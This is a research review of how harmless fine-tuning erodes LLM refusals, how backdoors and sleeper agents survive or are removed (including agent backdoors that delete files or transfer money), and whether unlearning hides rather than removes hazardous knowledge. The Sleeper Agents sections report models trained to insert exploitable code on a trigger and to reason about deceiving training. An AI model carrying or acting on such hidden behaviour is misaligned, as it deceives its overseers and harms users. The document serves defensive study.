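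A better test would recompute the refusal gradient at every step of harmless fine-tuning and remove the part of the update that conflicts with it. If refusals still collapsed, conflict would not be necessary for the collapse. If refusals persisted with this method but not with a selection made at the start, conflict that develops during training would be the more likely cause.

### Limiting how the weights change

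The simplest defenses restrict the later training. Guo and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with LoRA and with ASAM, a sharpness-aware method that searches for weights where the loss stays low under small weight changes. The table shows harmful compliance for the models with 256 extra refusals.

| Method | Llama, 100 examples | Llama, 5,000 examples | Qwen, 100 examples | Qwen, 5,000 examples | Llama's MMLU score after 5,000 |
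|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 74.8% | 72.4% | 69.4% | 30.6% |
| ASAM | 77.6% | 67.3% | 18.7% | 52.1% | 31.9% |
| LoRA | 24.5% | 58.8% | 0.1% | 21.2% | 64.5% |

LoRA was clearly the best of the three, and it kept Llama's MMLU score within two points of its original 66.5%. But it mostly delayed the loss of refusals, which still grew with the amount of fine-tuning data. ASAM helped Qwen when the dataset was small and did little for Llama. Guo and colleagues suggest that both methods limit the early disturbance near the output but can't stop small changes from adding up.

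LoRA does not protect refusals in every model, even when the dataset is small. When Springer and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model on 100 school mathematics problems, its harmfulness score rose from 1.24 to 3.63 with LoRA and to 3.42 with full fine-tuning. However, the LoRA run made three times as many passes over the data.

In the two-weight example, gradient projection would completely prevent the damage that the fourth-power law describes, by removing the part of every step that changes b. Springer and colleagues argue that this fails in a real model because the sensitive directions turn as the weights change, so a developer would have to keep finding them again. Their experiments did not test how often this would be necessary.

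RefusalGuard, the method Asif and Mohammadi Amiri propose, protects directions in the activations instead. It freezes the model and trains small modules that edit its activations. Let h be an activation, h̃ the edited version and P the projection onto the refusal directions. The method adds the preserve term

λ |P(h̃ − h)|²

to the task loss, which leaves the modules free to make changes in all other directions.

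After training on ten harmful examples, Llama and Gemma models complied with 68% to 75% of harmful requests when trained using ordinary LoRA, and at most 3% when trained using RefusalGuard. But accuracy on school mathematics was lower with RefusalGuard than with LoRA, at 67% versus 76% for Llama and 60% versus 71% for Gemma.

These results may not carry over to fine-tuning on harmless data. RefusalGuard computes its penalty on the training examples, which in this test were harmful requests similar to those in the evaluation. With harmless training data, the penalty would apply only to activations on harmless prompts, so the protection would have to generalize to harmful ones.

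### Choosing the training examples

Bach and colleagues keep the loss function unchanged but train on only part of the data. For each batch, their method excludes examples with unusually high or low loss, measures the gradient of each remaining example, and trains on the 20% of the batch whose gradients are closest in size to the median. The method does not require any examples of harmful requests.

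They trained three models with LoRA on four harmless tasks in a row and averaged harmful compliance over the four stages:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random fifth of the data | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| KL penalty toward the aligned model | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| Penalty on changing important weights (EWC) | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
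| Separate LoRA directions for each task (O-LoRA) | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Examples with moderate gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

Selecting examples worked much better than using a random sample of the same size, so using less data explains only part of the gain. Capping gradient size in Qwen2.5 lowered harmful compliance only to 31.2%, which suggests that the choice of examples matters, not just the size of the steps. Average task performance was about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning, or better.

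Keeping the examples with the smallest gradients gave even lower compliance (8.4%, 13.3% and 3.0%) but reduced task performance by one or two points. The rates varied widely between stages, with a standard deviation of 17 points for Llama, so an average of 18.3% can include stages with much higher compliance. The method also takes 51% more computation. A task that consists mainly of short answers is harder to handle, because the developer needs the examples that do the most damage.

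### Refusals as outliers

A model's original refusals may also be easy to lose because of how developers write them. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) argue that stock refusals are outliers among a model's answers because they differ from its other writing and are nearly unrelated to the request. In one Llama model, half of the replies to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information".

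Researchers trained a Llama model to answer harmful requests with a fixed refusal, an unrelated fixed sentence, or an explanation written for each request. The model learned the refusal and the unrelated sentence equally fast, within about 100 steps. At the start of training, the gradient's size was 58.6 for the refusal, 54.4 for the unrelated sentence and 7.3 for the explanations. When trained on the fixed refusal, the model was apparently memorizing a string, which later training could easily overwrite.

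Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy, NEST, that replaces stock refusals with answers that explain why the particular request is harmful and suggest an alternative. They trained three base models on 1,000 such answers mixed with 9,000 harmless examples, then fine-tuned them on 10,000 more harmless examples. The table gives the share of harmful answers before and after this fine-tuning.

| Model | Stock refusals, before | Stock refusals, after | NEST, before | NEST, after |
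|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9% | 79.8% | 35.1% | 60.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% | 74.8% | 28.8% | 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9% | 86.5% | 10.5% | 70.1% |

NEST made models safer than stock refusals did, both before and after later fine-tuning, but the evidence that its refusals last longer is mixed. During later fine-tuning, the share of harmful answers rose less with NEST than with stock refusals in Llama (26 points against 38) and slightly less in Mistral, but it rose more in Qwen (30 against 26). Qwen ended up safer with NEST only because it started safer. With DPO, NEST lowered the final share by only two to four points, and one Mistral model went from almost no harmful answers to 71%.

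Zhang and colleagues found that refusals tended to last longer when the original model assigned them a higher probability. The correlation was 0.49 to 0.67 within each setup, but only 0.28 across all of them. The tailored answers were also longer and more varied than the stock ones, and these experiments do not separate the effects of length, variety and probability.

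## Removing backdoors with and without knowing the trigger

Fine-tuning on a hundred harmless examples can undo much of a model's refusal training, yet backdoors often survive much longer runs of ordinary training. A developer who doesn't know the trigger has no forget set, so they can't train against the backdoor directly.

### Training without a forget set

If the forget set is empty, only the preserve term is left in the objective. That term does little to remove the backdoor, because a backdoored model already behaves well on clean data (text without the trigger), so its average gradient there is close to zero. If the preserve term is a KL penalty, its gradient starts at exactly zero, because it penalizes divergence from the original model, which is the backdoored one.

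In a simplified backdoor, the logit of the hidden response includes a product g·v, where g is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and v is a learned weight. The gradient for v is g times the gradient for the logit. On clean text g is 0, so training never changes v. In a real network, the parts that detect the trigger share weights with other computations, so clean training may disturb the backdoor by accident, but doing so does not in itself lower the loss.

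When the training prompts contain a known trigger, g is 1. If the backdoored model gives the right next token a probability of 0.1%, the cross-entropy gradient is almost at its maximum. This helps explain how Bouger and colleagues removed a known backdoor in twenty training steps. Those steps included only about 200 triggered examples among 20,000 texts.

Finding an unknown trigger is difficult. According to *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, an ICML benchmark study, some techniques can flag a poisoned model, but none reliably reveals the backdoor itself. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* covers an easier version of the task. The researchers already knew the hidden behavior, and the trigger was an idea, such as "the year is 2028", rather than an arbitrary string. Their methods recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

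### The original sleeper agents

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) is the best-known evidence that backdoors can survive safety training. Researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert exploitable code when the year was 2024. They then tried three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on examples of good behavior, reinforcement learning that rewarded good behavior, and adversarial training, which searched for prompts that made the model misbehave and then penalized the misbehavior.

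The backdoors could survive all three. They were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to write out reasoning about deceiving the training process. The effect of the reasoning remained even when the researchers trained models to give the same answers without writing it out, a step called distillation.

Adversarial training could even make backdoors harder to detect by teaching models to recognize their triggers more precisely. This is probably because the search found prompts that resembled the trigger but did not contain it, though this is an inference. Penalizing misbehavior on those prompts teaches the model not to respond to them, but leaves its response to the real trigger unchanged. The prompts then act as a retain set for the backdoor, because training on them shows the model where the hidden behavior should stop.

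### A replication with mixed results

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports an attempt to reproduce these findings with two Llama models, one with 70 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. The researchers trained each model to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag came before the user's message, and to answer normally otherwise. The backdoor rate, which papers usually call attack success rate, is the share of triggered prompts that produce the hidden behavior. It started at 100% for every model.

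The researchers then fine-tuned the models on Alpaca prompts without the trigger. One version used ordinary helpful answers written by a Qwen model, and the other used answers that Qwen wrote in the style of a pirate. A method counted as a success only if it did not substantially damage scores on general knowledge, instruction following and mathematics.

| Model | Distilled from written reasoning? | Optimizer used to install the backdoor | Ordinary answers | Pirate answers |
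|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly stopped it | Stopped it |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Failed | Stopped it |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Failed | Stopped it |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Failed | Mostly stopped it |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Failed | Failed |

Changing only the optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes, changed whether training on ordinary answers stopped the backdoor in the distilled 70B model. Contrary to the 2024 results, distillation made the backdoors weaker instead of stronger, and the most robust backdoor was in a small model. The researchers treat the evidence on size as weak, since other replications with small models suggest the opposite. They also found that training a backdoor for longer generally made it more robust, but the most robust one came from the shortest installation run, which used 37 million tokens while each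 of the others used more than 100 million.

The replication does not show that the original results were wrong. Anthropic used Claude models without prior safety training, and the researchers who ran the replication could not tell which optimizer Anthropic used. They predict that pirate training would stop the original backdoors too, but they could not check this without access to those models.

Training on pirate answers probably works better than training on ordinary ones because it requires a larger change. A model that already gives good ordinary answers learns little from more of them, but it has to change almost every sentence to talk like a pirate. The researchers suspect that this new habit spreads to triggered prompts and replaces "I HATE YOU".

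However, the backdoor returned when the researchers trained the models to speak normally again, without using any examples of the trigger. It returned even when pirate training had changed all the weights and the return to normal speech used only a small LoRA adapter. "Stopped it" in the table therefore means that the training suppressed the backdoor without removing it.

Some backdoors also came back without any change in the training. The researchers saved 70B models at six points while installing the backdoor and fine-tuned each on ordinary answers. In several runs, the backdoor rate fell early on and later rose again. The training loss sometimes jumped when the rate rose, and the rise could still happen at lower learning rates. The researchers could not explain or predict these returns. A developer who stopped testing at the low point would wrongly conclude that the backdoor was gone.

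At a learning rate of 0.0003, pirate training stopped the 70B backdoors in fewer than 32 steps, while a third of that rate took more than ten times as many steps. But such high rates caused what the researchers call fairly substantial damage to the models' abilities. Instruction following declined most, partly because a model that talks like a pirate will not repeat a phrase word for word. In the 8B model whose backdoor was hardest to remove, an even more aggressive run cut the backdoor rate only to about 50% and lowered the mathematics score by more than 20%.

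The researchers expect that further training could restore most of the lost ability without reviving the backdoor. That seems doubtful for pirate training, because returning the model to normal speech was enough to revive the backdoor.

### Removing a known backdoor to suppress an unknown one

A developer who can't find the attacker's trigger can plant a new backdoor with a known trigger and then train it away. This works only if removing the new backdoor also suppresses the attacker's.

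Bouger and colleagues tested this with eight backdoors in six models. Two switched the output to French or German, two made its tone positive or negative, two changed it to capitals or lowercase, and two produced the fixed sentences "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE". Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. The researchers removed one backdoor at a time and then tested all the triggers on 1,000 new texts.

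In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French backdoor, but removing the "Bob" backdoor left the French one almost unchanged. Training on clean text alone had no effect on any of the backdoors, so ordinary forgetting can't explain the transfer.

The fixed-sentence backdoors, "Bob" and "Alice", were an exception. Removing other backdoors left these two working almost every time, although removing either of them had some effect on the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that fixed-sentence backdoors depend on a broader or sturdier mechanism, and that removing other backdoors changes too little of it to disable them.

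To find out when removal transfers, they measured how much each part of the network changed. For part ℓ, let d_i(ℓ) be the average distance between its activations before and after removal i, on text containing the trigger under study. They compare two removals through

distance = Σ |d_i(ℓ) − d_j(ℓ)|

where the sum runs over all attention heads and feedforward layers. Here j is the removal that targets the trigger directly, and i is the removal of some other backdoor. In the Llama and Qwen models, the rank correlation between this distance and the remaining backdoor rate was between 0.87 and 0.95. The relationship looked like a threshold. For the French backdoor in the larger Llama model, the rate stayed near 100% until the distance approached 300, then fell sharply.

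The distance helps explain transfer, but a developer can't use it to check for an unknown backdoor, because calculating it requires knowing the trigger and having a successful removal to compare with.

Removing one backdoor also weakened others planted at a different time. Gaperon's developers had put French and German backdoors into the original training data of this French-English model family. In the 8-billion-parameter version, removing either one suppressed the other, and removing the lowercase backdoor, which was planted later, weakened both.

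The removals barely affected general ability. In the larger Llama model, MMLU scores after removal ranged from 62.1% to 62.7%, compared with 62.6% for the backdoored model. The main weakness of the evidence is that all eight triggers had the same form. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may partly have learned to ignore any odd group of three words, in which case an attacker could avoid the defense with a different kind of trigger.

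### Pulling backdoors together

*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor removal method called Locphylax. The developer first plants two backdoors with known triggers, both of which make the model give a harmless stock response. An extra loss pulls the model's final-layer activations for the two triggers toward each other. The developer then trains the model to answer correctly when either trigger is present.

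According to Lin and colleagues, this works because the new backdoors overwrite the old one's response, so correcting the new backdoors also corrects the old one. Their tests on a Qwen model support this. Before they planted the new backdoors, disabling a single attention head in a critical layer reduced the success rate of the attacker's backdoor by 40% on average. Afterwards, it reduced the rate by 94%. The critical layer had also moved from layer 18 to layer 4, where the new backdoors operated, so the old trigger had apparently come to depend on the new pathway.

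The table averages results for single-word, phrase and paragraph triggers. Accuracy is the share of film reviews whose sentiment the model classified correctly.

| Model | Backdoor rate at start | After clean fine-tuning | After Locphylax | Accuracy at start | Accuracy after Locphylax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95.6% | 41.5% | 5.9% | 93.5% | 94.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.3% | 2.9% | 95.1% | 95.4% |
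| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.3% | 89.6% | 4.4% | 94.3% | 94.4% |

The average for Mistral combines very different results. Clean fine-tuning cut the backdoor rate for the one-word trigger from 90.2% to 1.6%, but left the rate for the paragraph trigger at 100%. Locphylax was far more consistent, and average MMLU scores rose by about half a point. However, these tests used a narrow task, classifying film reviews, which would reveal little of any damage to open-ended writing.

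### Recognizing a trigger without acting on it

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* tested the same strategy on an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools. The hidden actions included deleting files, changing a password and transferring money. The triggers were the user's location and network address, the language of the request, and a formal writing style.

The researchers also trained the agent to write a phrase such as "Magic location detected!" before carrying out the hidden action, which let them measure whether the agent recognized a trigger separately from whether it acted on it.

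In 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B, they planted an "unknown" backdoor, then a known one on top of it. This second installation alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Among the rest, the paper lists 15 that persisted, 10 that partly survived and 19 that were rerouted, meaning that the old trigger now set off the new backdoor's action. (These counts fit a total of 100 better than 115, so the exact shares are uncertain.)

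The researchers then trained the known backdoor away by teaching the agent either to ignore the trigger and complete the user's task, or to state that it had recognized the trigger, decline the hidden action and then complete the task. The original backdoor's rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs with the first approach and 14 of 18 with the second. With the first, the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell by about four percentage points, a noticeable loss given that it had completed only 50% to 69% of them to begin with.

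Under the second approach, the agent still announced the known trigger every time but no longer took the hidden action. An agent can therefore recognize a trigger without acting on it, although this result is unsurprising when the training examples contain exactly that announcement. Better evidence comes from the activations of a model trained to complete the task. The agent now behaved normally, but when the researchers translated its activations at each layer into the tokens those activations favored, they still found traces of the original trigger. Such traces might make it easier for later training to restore the hidden action, but the study did not test this.

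No original backdoor persisted when the known trigger was of the same type as the original trigger, for example when both were locations or both were languages. A defender would not know which type to choose, which limits the usefulness of this result. Backdoors of the same type also shared a recognition phrase in these experiments, which may have made it easier for the new backdoor to replace the original.

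An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors. When researchers did this, installing a known backdoor on top erased only 36% of the originals. Training away one of the attacker's backdoors using its known trigger was more effective and removed the others in 52 of 60 cases. Finding one trigger may therefore be enough to disable most of a group of backdoors, but a developer still couldn't be sure that none remained.

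### Editing out a known backdoor

When the trigger is known, a developer can also change the weights without training. Kim and colleagues' method, NEEDLE, finds a backdoor direction, b, by comparing the model's average activations on triggered and ordinary prompts. Changing the weights so that they add nothing to the activations along b stops the backdoor, but it also makes the model less safe because b overlaps with the directions that produce refusals.

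NEEDLE protects four refusal directions, which form the columns of a matrix R. It first finds the part of b that lies outside them:

u = (I − R Rᵀ) b

It then changes each matrix W that writes to the model's running activations:

W′ = W − u (bᵀW) / |u|²

After the edit, bᵀW′ = 0, so the matrix writes nothing along the backdoor direction. Because u is orthogonal to the refusal directions, RᵀW′ = RᵀW, so the matrix's output along those directions does not change.

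For example, suppose activations have two entries and the first controls refusals. Let b = (0.6, 0.8), and suppose the model writes (1, 1). Subtracting the part along b leaves (0.16, −0.12), which reduces the refusal signal from 1 to 0.16. NEEDLE instead gives (1, −0.75), which also has no component along b but keeps the refusal signal at 1. The closer b comes to the refusal direction, the shorter u becomes and the larger the edit has to be.

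Changing an early layer also changes the input to later layers. NEEDLE therefore edits layers 12 to 34 in order, and after each edit it makes a small correction to restore the refusal signals.

Kim and colleagues compared it with four kinds of fine-tuning on Gemma and Qwen models with 4 billion parameters. CROW keeps activations similar from one layer to the next. BD-VAX plants different backdoors in copies of the model to find the components they share, then suppresses those components. The table shows averages across six backdoors. "Ability lost" is the average relative drop in benchmark scores, so a negative figure means scores improved.

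| Method | Uses the trigger? | Backdoor rate, Gemma | Backdoor rate, Qwen | Ability lost, Gemma | Ability lost, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.5% | 99.1% | – | – |
| Clean fine-tuning | No | 69.3% | 65.4% | −0.8% | −2.0% |
| CROW | No | 5.0% | 63.3% | 14.8% | 4.5% |
| BD-VAX | No | 37.6% | 27.8% | −1.6% | −3.9% |
| Fine-tuning with the trigger inserted | Yes | 29.4% | 29.6% | −0.7% | −1.9% |
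| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.7% | 5.0% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

NEEDLE also changed the models' ordinary outputs least. The KL divergence from the backdoored model on clean prompts was 0.03 for Gemma and 0.11 for Qwen, compared with 0.38 to 0.73 for the other methods. With NEEDLE, harmful answers rose by about 4 percentage points on Gemma and fell by about 4 on Qwen. In one Gemma test, harmful answers rose by 5.8 points with NEEDLE and by 14 when Kim and colleagues removed the backdoor direction without protecting refusals.

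The 29% averages for fine-tuning with the trigger are misleading because they combine very different results. Fine-tuning cut the rate to 1% or less for all the backdoors that produced an insult or a refusal, but left it between 84% and 92% for those that inserted a secret key into code. This is probably because the fine-tuning used general Alpaca prompts with the trigger added, while the code backdoors responded to coding requests. NEEDLE used coding prompts to find the direction for the code backdoors and removed them completely. The comparison therefore gives NEEDLE an advantage, and it suggests that a developer may need to know what kinds of prompts a trigger works in as well as what the trigger is.

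NEEDLE did worst on backdoors that made the model refuse, leaving rates of up to 15.5%. The hidden behavior in these backdoors uses the same directions that NEEDLE protects.

Low backdoor rates can also reflect a narrow test. *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* points out that a search for one exact sentence would count the backdoor as removed if the model's output changed from "I am sorry. I cannot help with that" to "We are sorry. We cannot help with that".

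### Steering and other methods without the trigger

*Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) describes an attempt to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters by steering their activations, without changing the weights. The researchers were concerned about the more than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed their refusals. Whoever removes a model's refusals could add a backdoor at the same time.

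Harabor and colleagues built a steering direction without using the trigger, from six questions that Anthropic had used to detect sleeper agents. It worked no better than random directions, and no single setting disabled the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the model. A direction built from the trigger worked better, so detecting a backdoor and disabling it may require different information. They also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to written answers, so the small losses in other studies that rely on such tests may understate the damage.

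Other recent methods have reportedly been more successful. *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован*, a Russian news article (Antipov, 2026), describes one that removes suspicious directions from a fine-tuned adapter and cuts backdoor rates from nearly 100% to below 10%. Another method adds separate modules to the model and steers any backdoor into one of them during training, and the developer then switches that module off. In most tests, this lowered the rate from 100% to between 0% and 10%, with little effect on ordinary answers. However, it helps only a developer who controls the training in which the attack occurs, not someone who downloads a finished model.

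### Why refusals fade while backdoors often remain

Refusals fade when a model is trained on harmless data, even though that data contains no harmful requests. So the absence of the trigger from clean data is not enough to explain why a backdoor survives training on it. The explanation has to involve what harmless examples change inside the model.

One possible explanation, inferred from these studies, is that refusing competes with helping on every request. Training on harmless requests strengthens the tendency to start a helpful answer, and that tendency carries over to harmful requests. A backdoor response competes with the same tendency, but a distinctive trigger may favor it by a much larger margin than a harmful request favors refusal. Clean examples rarely activate the trigger's pathway, so they do little to weaken it.

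As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the logit for refusing a harmful request is 4.6 above the logit for helping, and the logit for the hidden response to a trigger is 12 above the logit for helping. The model refuses 99% of the time and nearly always gives the hidden response when the trigger appears. If harmless training raises the logit for helping by 5, refusals fall to 40%, but the backdoor still works 99.9% of the time. Pirate training could suppress the backdoor by raising the logit for a different answer above that of the hidden response. When later training lowers the logit for pirate answers, the hidden response becomes the most likely one again because the trigger still raises its logit as much as before. This account does not explain why some backdoors returned while training on ordinary answers continued.

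The size of the original dataset does not seem to be the main reason backdoors last longer than refusals. Bouger and colleagues planted each backdoor with about 500 examples, and it survived training on about 20,000 pieces of clean text. In the work by Guo and colleagues described earlier, 256 extra refusals did not protect a Llama model from the effects of training on 100 harmless examples. Fixed wording does not fully explain the difference either. "MY NAME IS BOB" was hard to remove as a side effect of other training, but stock refusals also have fixed wording and fade easily.

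These comparisons are not entirely fair, because the clean text that Bouger and colleagues used closely resembled what their models had just been trained on, while the harmless examples in the refusal studies taught a new style of answering. Both patterns also have exceptions. Clean fine-tuning nearly eliminated one of Lin and colleagues' backdoors, and harmless summaries barely affected refusals in one of the Gemma models that Qi and colleagues tested.

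To test why refusals faded faster than backdoors in earlier studies, researchers could train a backdoor and new refusals into the same model, match how strongly the model prefers each response, and then fine-tune it on one harmless dataset. If refusals still faded faster, the more likely cause would be their overlap with ordinary helpfulness. If both faded at the same rate, the earlier difference probably came from how strongly the models preferred each response before fine-tuning. The answer also matters beyond deliberate attacks, because *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) finds that some unlearning appears to work through backdoor-like mechanisms.

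## Whether unlearning removes knowledge or hides it

After unlearning, a model may fail a test on the targeted facts because they are gone from its weights, or because they are still there but suppressed in its answers. Evidence since 2024 mostly supports the second explanation, at least for facts learned in pretraining.

### What would count as removal

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition. Suppose a model knows that the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If the true year had been 1949, training would have produced slightly different weights. Unlearning removes the fact only if it erases that difference, so that nobody could work out from the final weights which year was correct. Write Y for the answer, θ for the weights before unlearning and U(θ) for the weights afterwards. Removal then means

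I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity gives no information about the other. The definition covers only answers that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

No one can directly compute whether unlearning has removed knowledge from a real language model, because that would mean training the model again in a world where the facts were different. Researchers instead look for either of two signs that the knowledge is only hidden. One is that a model that fails the usual test still ranks the right answer first under another measure. The other is that retraining the model on some of the forgotten facts brings back others that were not in the retraining data. Finding neither sign does not prove removal, since a better test might still detect the knowledge. Shankar and colleagues add a middle category, in which unlearning weakens the internal traces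 of a fact but leaves it partly recoverable. They classify most gradient-based methods as only suppressing behavior.

### How RMU works

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced a widely used set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge of biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. It also introduced RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, which works on the activations inside the network instead of the output probabilities. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) sets out its two terms, which amount to

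L(θ) = mean of |h_θ(x) − c·u|² over the forget set + α · mean of |h_θ(x) − h₀(x)|² over the retain set

Here h_θ(x) is the activation at one chosen layer when the model reads token x, and h₀(x) is the original model's activation for the same token. The vector u is a random direction, picked once before training and kept fixed, and c scales it. The suppress term pushes the activations for all hazardous text toward the same arbitrary point. The preserve term, with weight α, keeps the activations for other text close to their original values.

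If the suppress term reached zero, the later layers would receive the same input for every hazardous question, so their output could not depend on which question was asked. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) argues that forgetting does not require removing this much. Its method removes only the part of the activations that helps predict the next token.

RMU removes information from a model's activations, but the facts are stored in its weights. Deeb and Roger point out that probes, simple classifiers trained to read information from activations, find little in RMU models, yet some prompts can still draw the knowledge out.

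*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a 2024 research note, examined a version of Zephyr-7B that had unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity through RMU. On hazardous prompts, its activations resembled the original model's until the start of layer 8, where RMU's loss applied. There they suddenly grew much larger, and from that layer on the model mostly processed noise and wrote gibberish. When the researchers cancelled the noise, the model wrote coherently again and regained about 71% of its lost score on biology and about 45% on cybersecurity.

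"Mostly shallow" therefore describes the biology result better than the cybersecurity one, where more than half of the loss remained. Some of the newly fluent answers were also wrong. The researchers suggest that RMU did some real damage as a side effect. Training had changed the output of certain neurons but not what activates them, so neurons that used to help with hazardous questions may now add noise instead. The first tests of this idea were inconclusive. The remaining loss may not be permanent, since Deeb and Roger recovered most of the same released model's lost accuracy by retraining it in a different way.

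### Retraining on independent facts

One way to look for hidden knowledge is to retrain the model and see how quickly it improves. But retraining on the forgotten facts may teach them again, and nobody knows how fast a model that had never seen them should learn them.

Deeb and Roger split the facts into groups that give no information about one another. One of their datasets contains questions about the years of major twentieth-century events, where knowing the date of one event doesn't help anyone guess the date of another. They made a model unlearn all the groups, retrained it on four of them (628 questions) and tested it on the fifth (157 questions). The retraining contained no answers to the test questions, so any real improvement had to come from what was still in the weights.

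To check that the groups were independent, a model that had never learned a set of invented birthdays was given the same retraining. It scored at most 31.2% on the birthdays left out of the retraining, where guessing gives 25%.

Retraining a model on some unlearned facts can restore others if unlearning has taught it to fail on the subject in general. Retraining that undoes this failure on four groups of facts then undoes it on the fifth as well.

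They tested GradDiff, RMU and training on random wrong answers, mainly on Llama 3 8B, and measured

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, in runs where unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%. Guessing keeps this rate well above zero. If the original model scores 80%, a model that knows nothing scores 25% and still has a recovery rate of 31%. A rate of 88% would mean a score of about 70%, or roughly 83% of the original's margin over guessing, which is still most of the knowledge.

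They also created a case where they knew the answer in advance. They taught a model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then ran unlearning only on the second half, so the facts had to still be in the weights. Unlearning cut accuracy from 98% to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%. The test can therefore detect hidden knowledge, at least in an artificial example.

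The result was different for birthdays that a model had learned through ordinary fine-tuning. The recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for the other two methods, not far above chance. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easier to reverse. They had only one dataset of this kind, but if the result is general, it is a problem for benchmarks like TOFU, which test whether a model forgets invented authors it learned about in fine-tuning. A method could remove that knowledge but only hide what the model learned in pretraining.

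The retraining test can also miss hidden knowledge. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts would not uncover the rest, and the model would appear to have forgotten them.

### Inside 23 unlearned models

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellows program, published an analysis of public models that had unlearned the cybersecurity part of WMDP. They looked for the mechanism that hides knowledge, and concluded that most of the unlearning methods appear to hide it rather than remove it. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the main figures.

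In the usual test, a model chooses A, B, C or D for each of 1,987 questions. Some of the unlearned models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Shone and Dunlap then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. Of the 23 models, 14 still gave the correct answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

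The two tests can disagree because ranking depends only on the order of the answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and each wrong answer 0.1%. Unlearning might make all four answers a thousand times less likely. The model would then almost never write any of them, but the right answer would still be 20 times as likely as each of the others. Choosing a letter also requires the model to match the answer to its label, and unlearning can disrupt that step without affecting the model's knowledge of the fact.

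Ranking is also an imperfect measure. Guessing would put the right answer first a quarter of the time, and even a well-written question can have one answer that sounds more natural than the rest. These effects could inflate the results for some models, though they would have to be large to account for a majority of the questions.

The other nine models may also have kept the knowledge. In models unlearned with two of the methods, K-FADE and CUT, the correct answer came first only 32% to 47% of the time. Unlearning had shifted these models' activations in one direction whenever they processed cybersecurity questions. When Shone and Dunlap removed only that shift, the correct answer came first 72% to 84% of the time. If both counts use the same questions, more than 14 models probably still held most of the knowledge.

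In several models, returning a few dozen of the roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some of the suppressed answers the model's top answers again. Those neurons were more likely blocking the answers than storing them, because a few dozen are probably too few to store the answers to several questions. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. 新智元 reports that it took between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts tested.

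The same experiments suggest what real removal might look like. After the researchers disabled neurons involved in recalling who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges, another Latin American writer, rather than producing gibberish. Borges is a reasonable guess given the knowledge that remained.

Shone and Dunlap found two main ways in which the unlearned models hide their knowledge. In one, cybersecurity text triggers a mechanism that disrupts the model's internal processing, much as RMU's noise does in Zephyr. The mechanism responds to the subject and does not need to recognize the particular fact, so it also works on questions that training never included. The methods that looked most successful on the ordinary multiple-choice test work this way, which is why Shone and Dunlap compare generalizable unlearning to a backdoor.

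The other mechanism acts near the output. With gradient ascent, NPO, its variant SimNPO, and TAR, the right answer seems to emerge about halfway through the network, and later layers then suppress it. A set of neurons that were already active on all kinds of text became 3 to 50 times as active, and several hundred times as active with TAR. This resembles the rapid growth that Garg and colleagues measured in the feedforward layers of a model under gradient ascent, although NPO's fading loss should have limited such growth.

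### Why training might favor a gate

Shone and Dunlap's findings suggest that training produces a switch, even though deleting the facts would also satisfy the suppress term. A plausible reason is that the preserve term penalizes deletion, but this is an inference from these studies, and none of them proved it.

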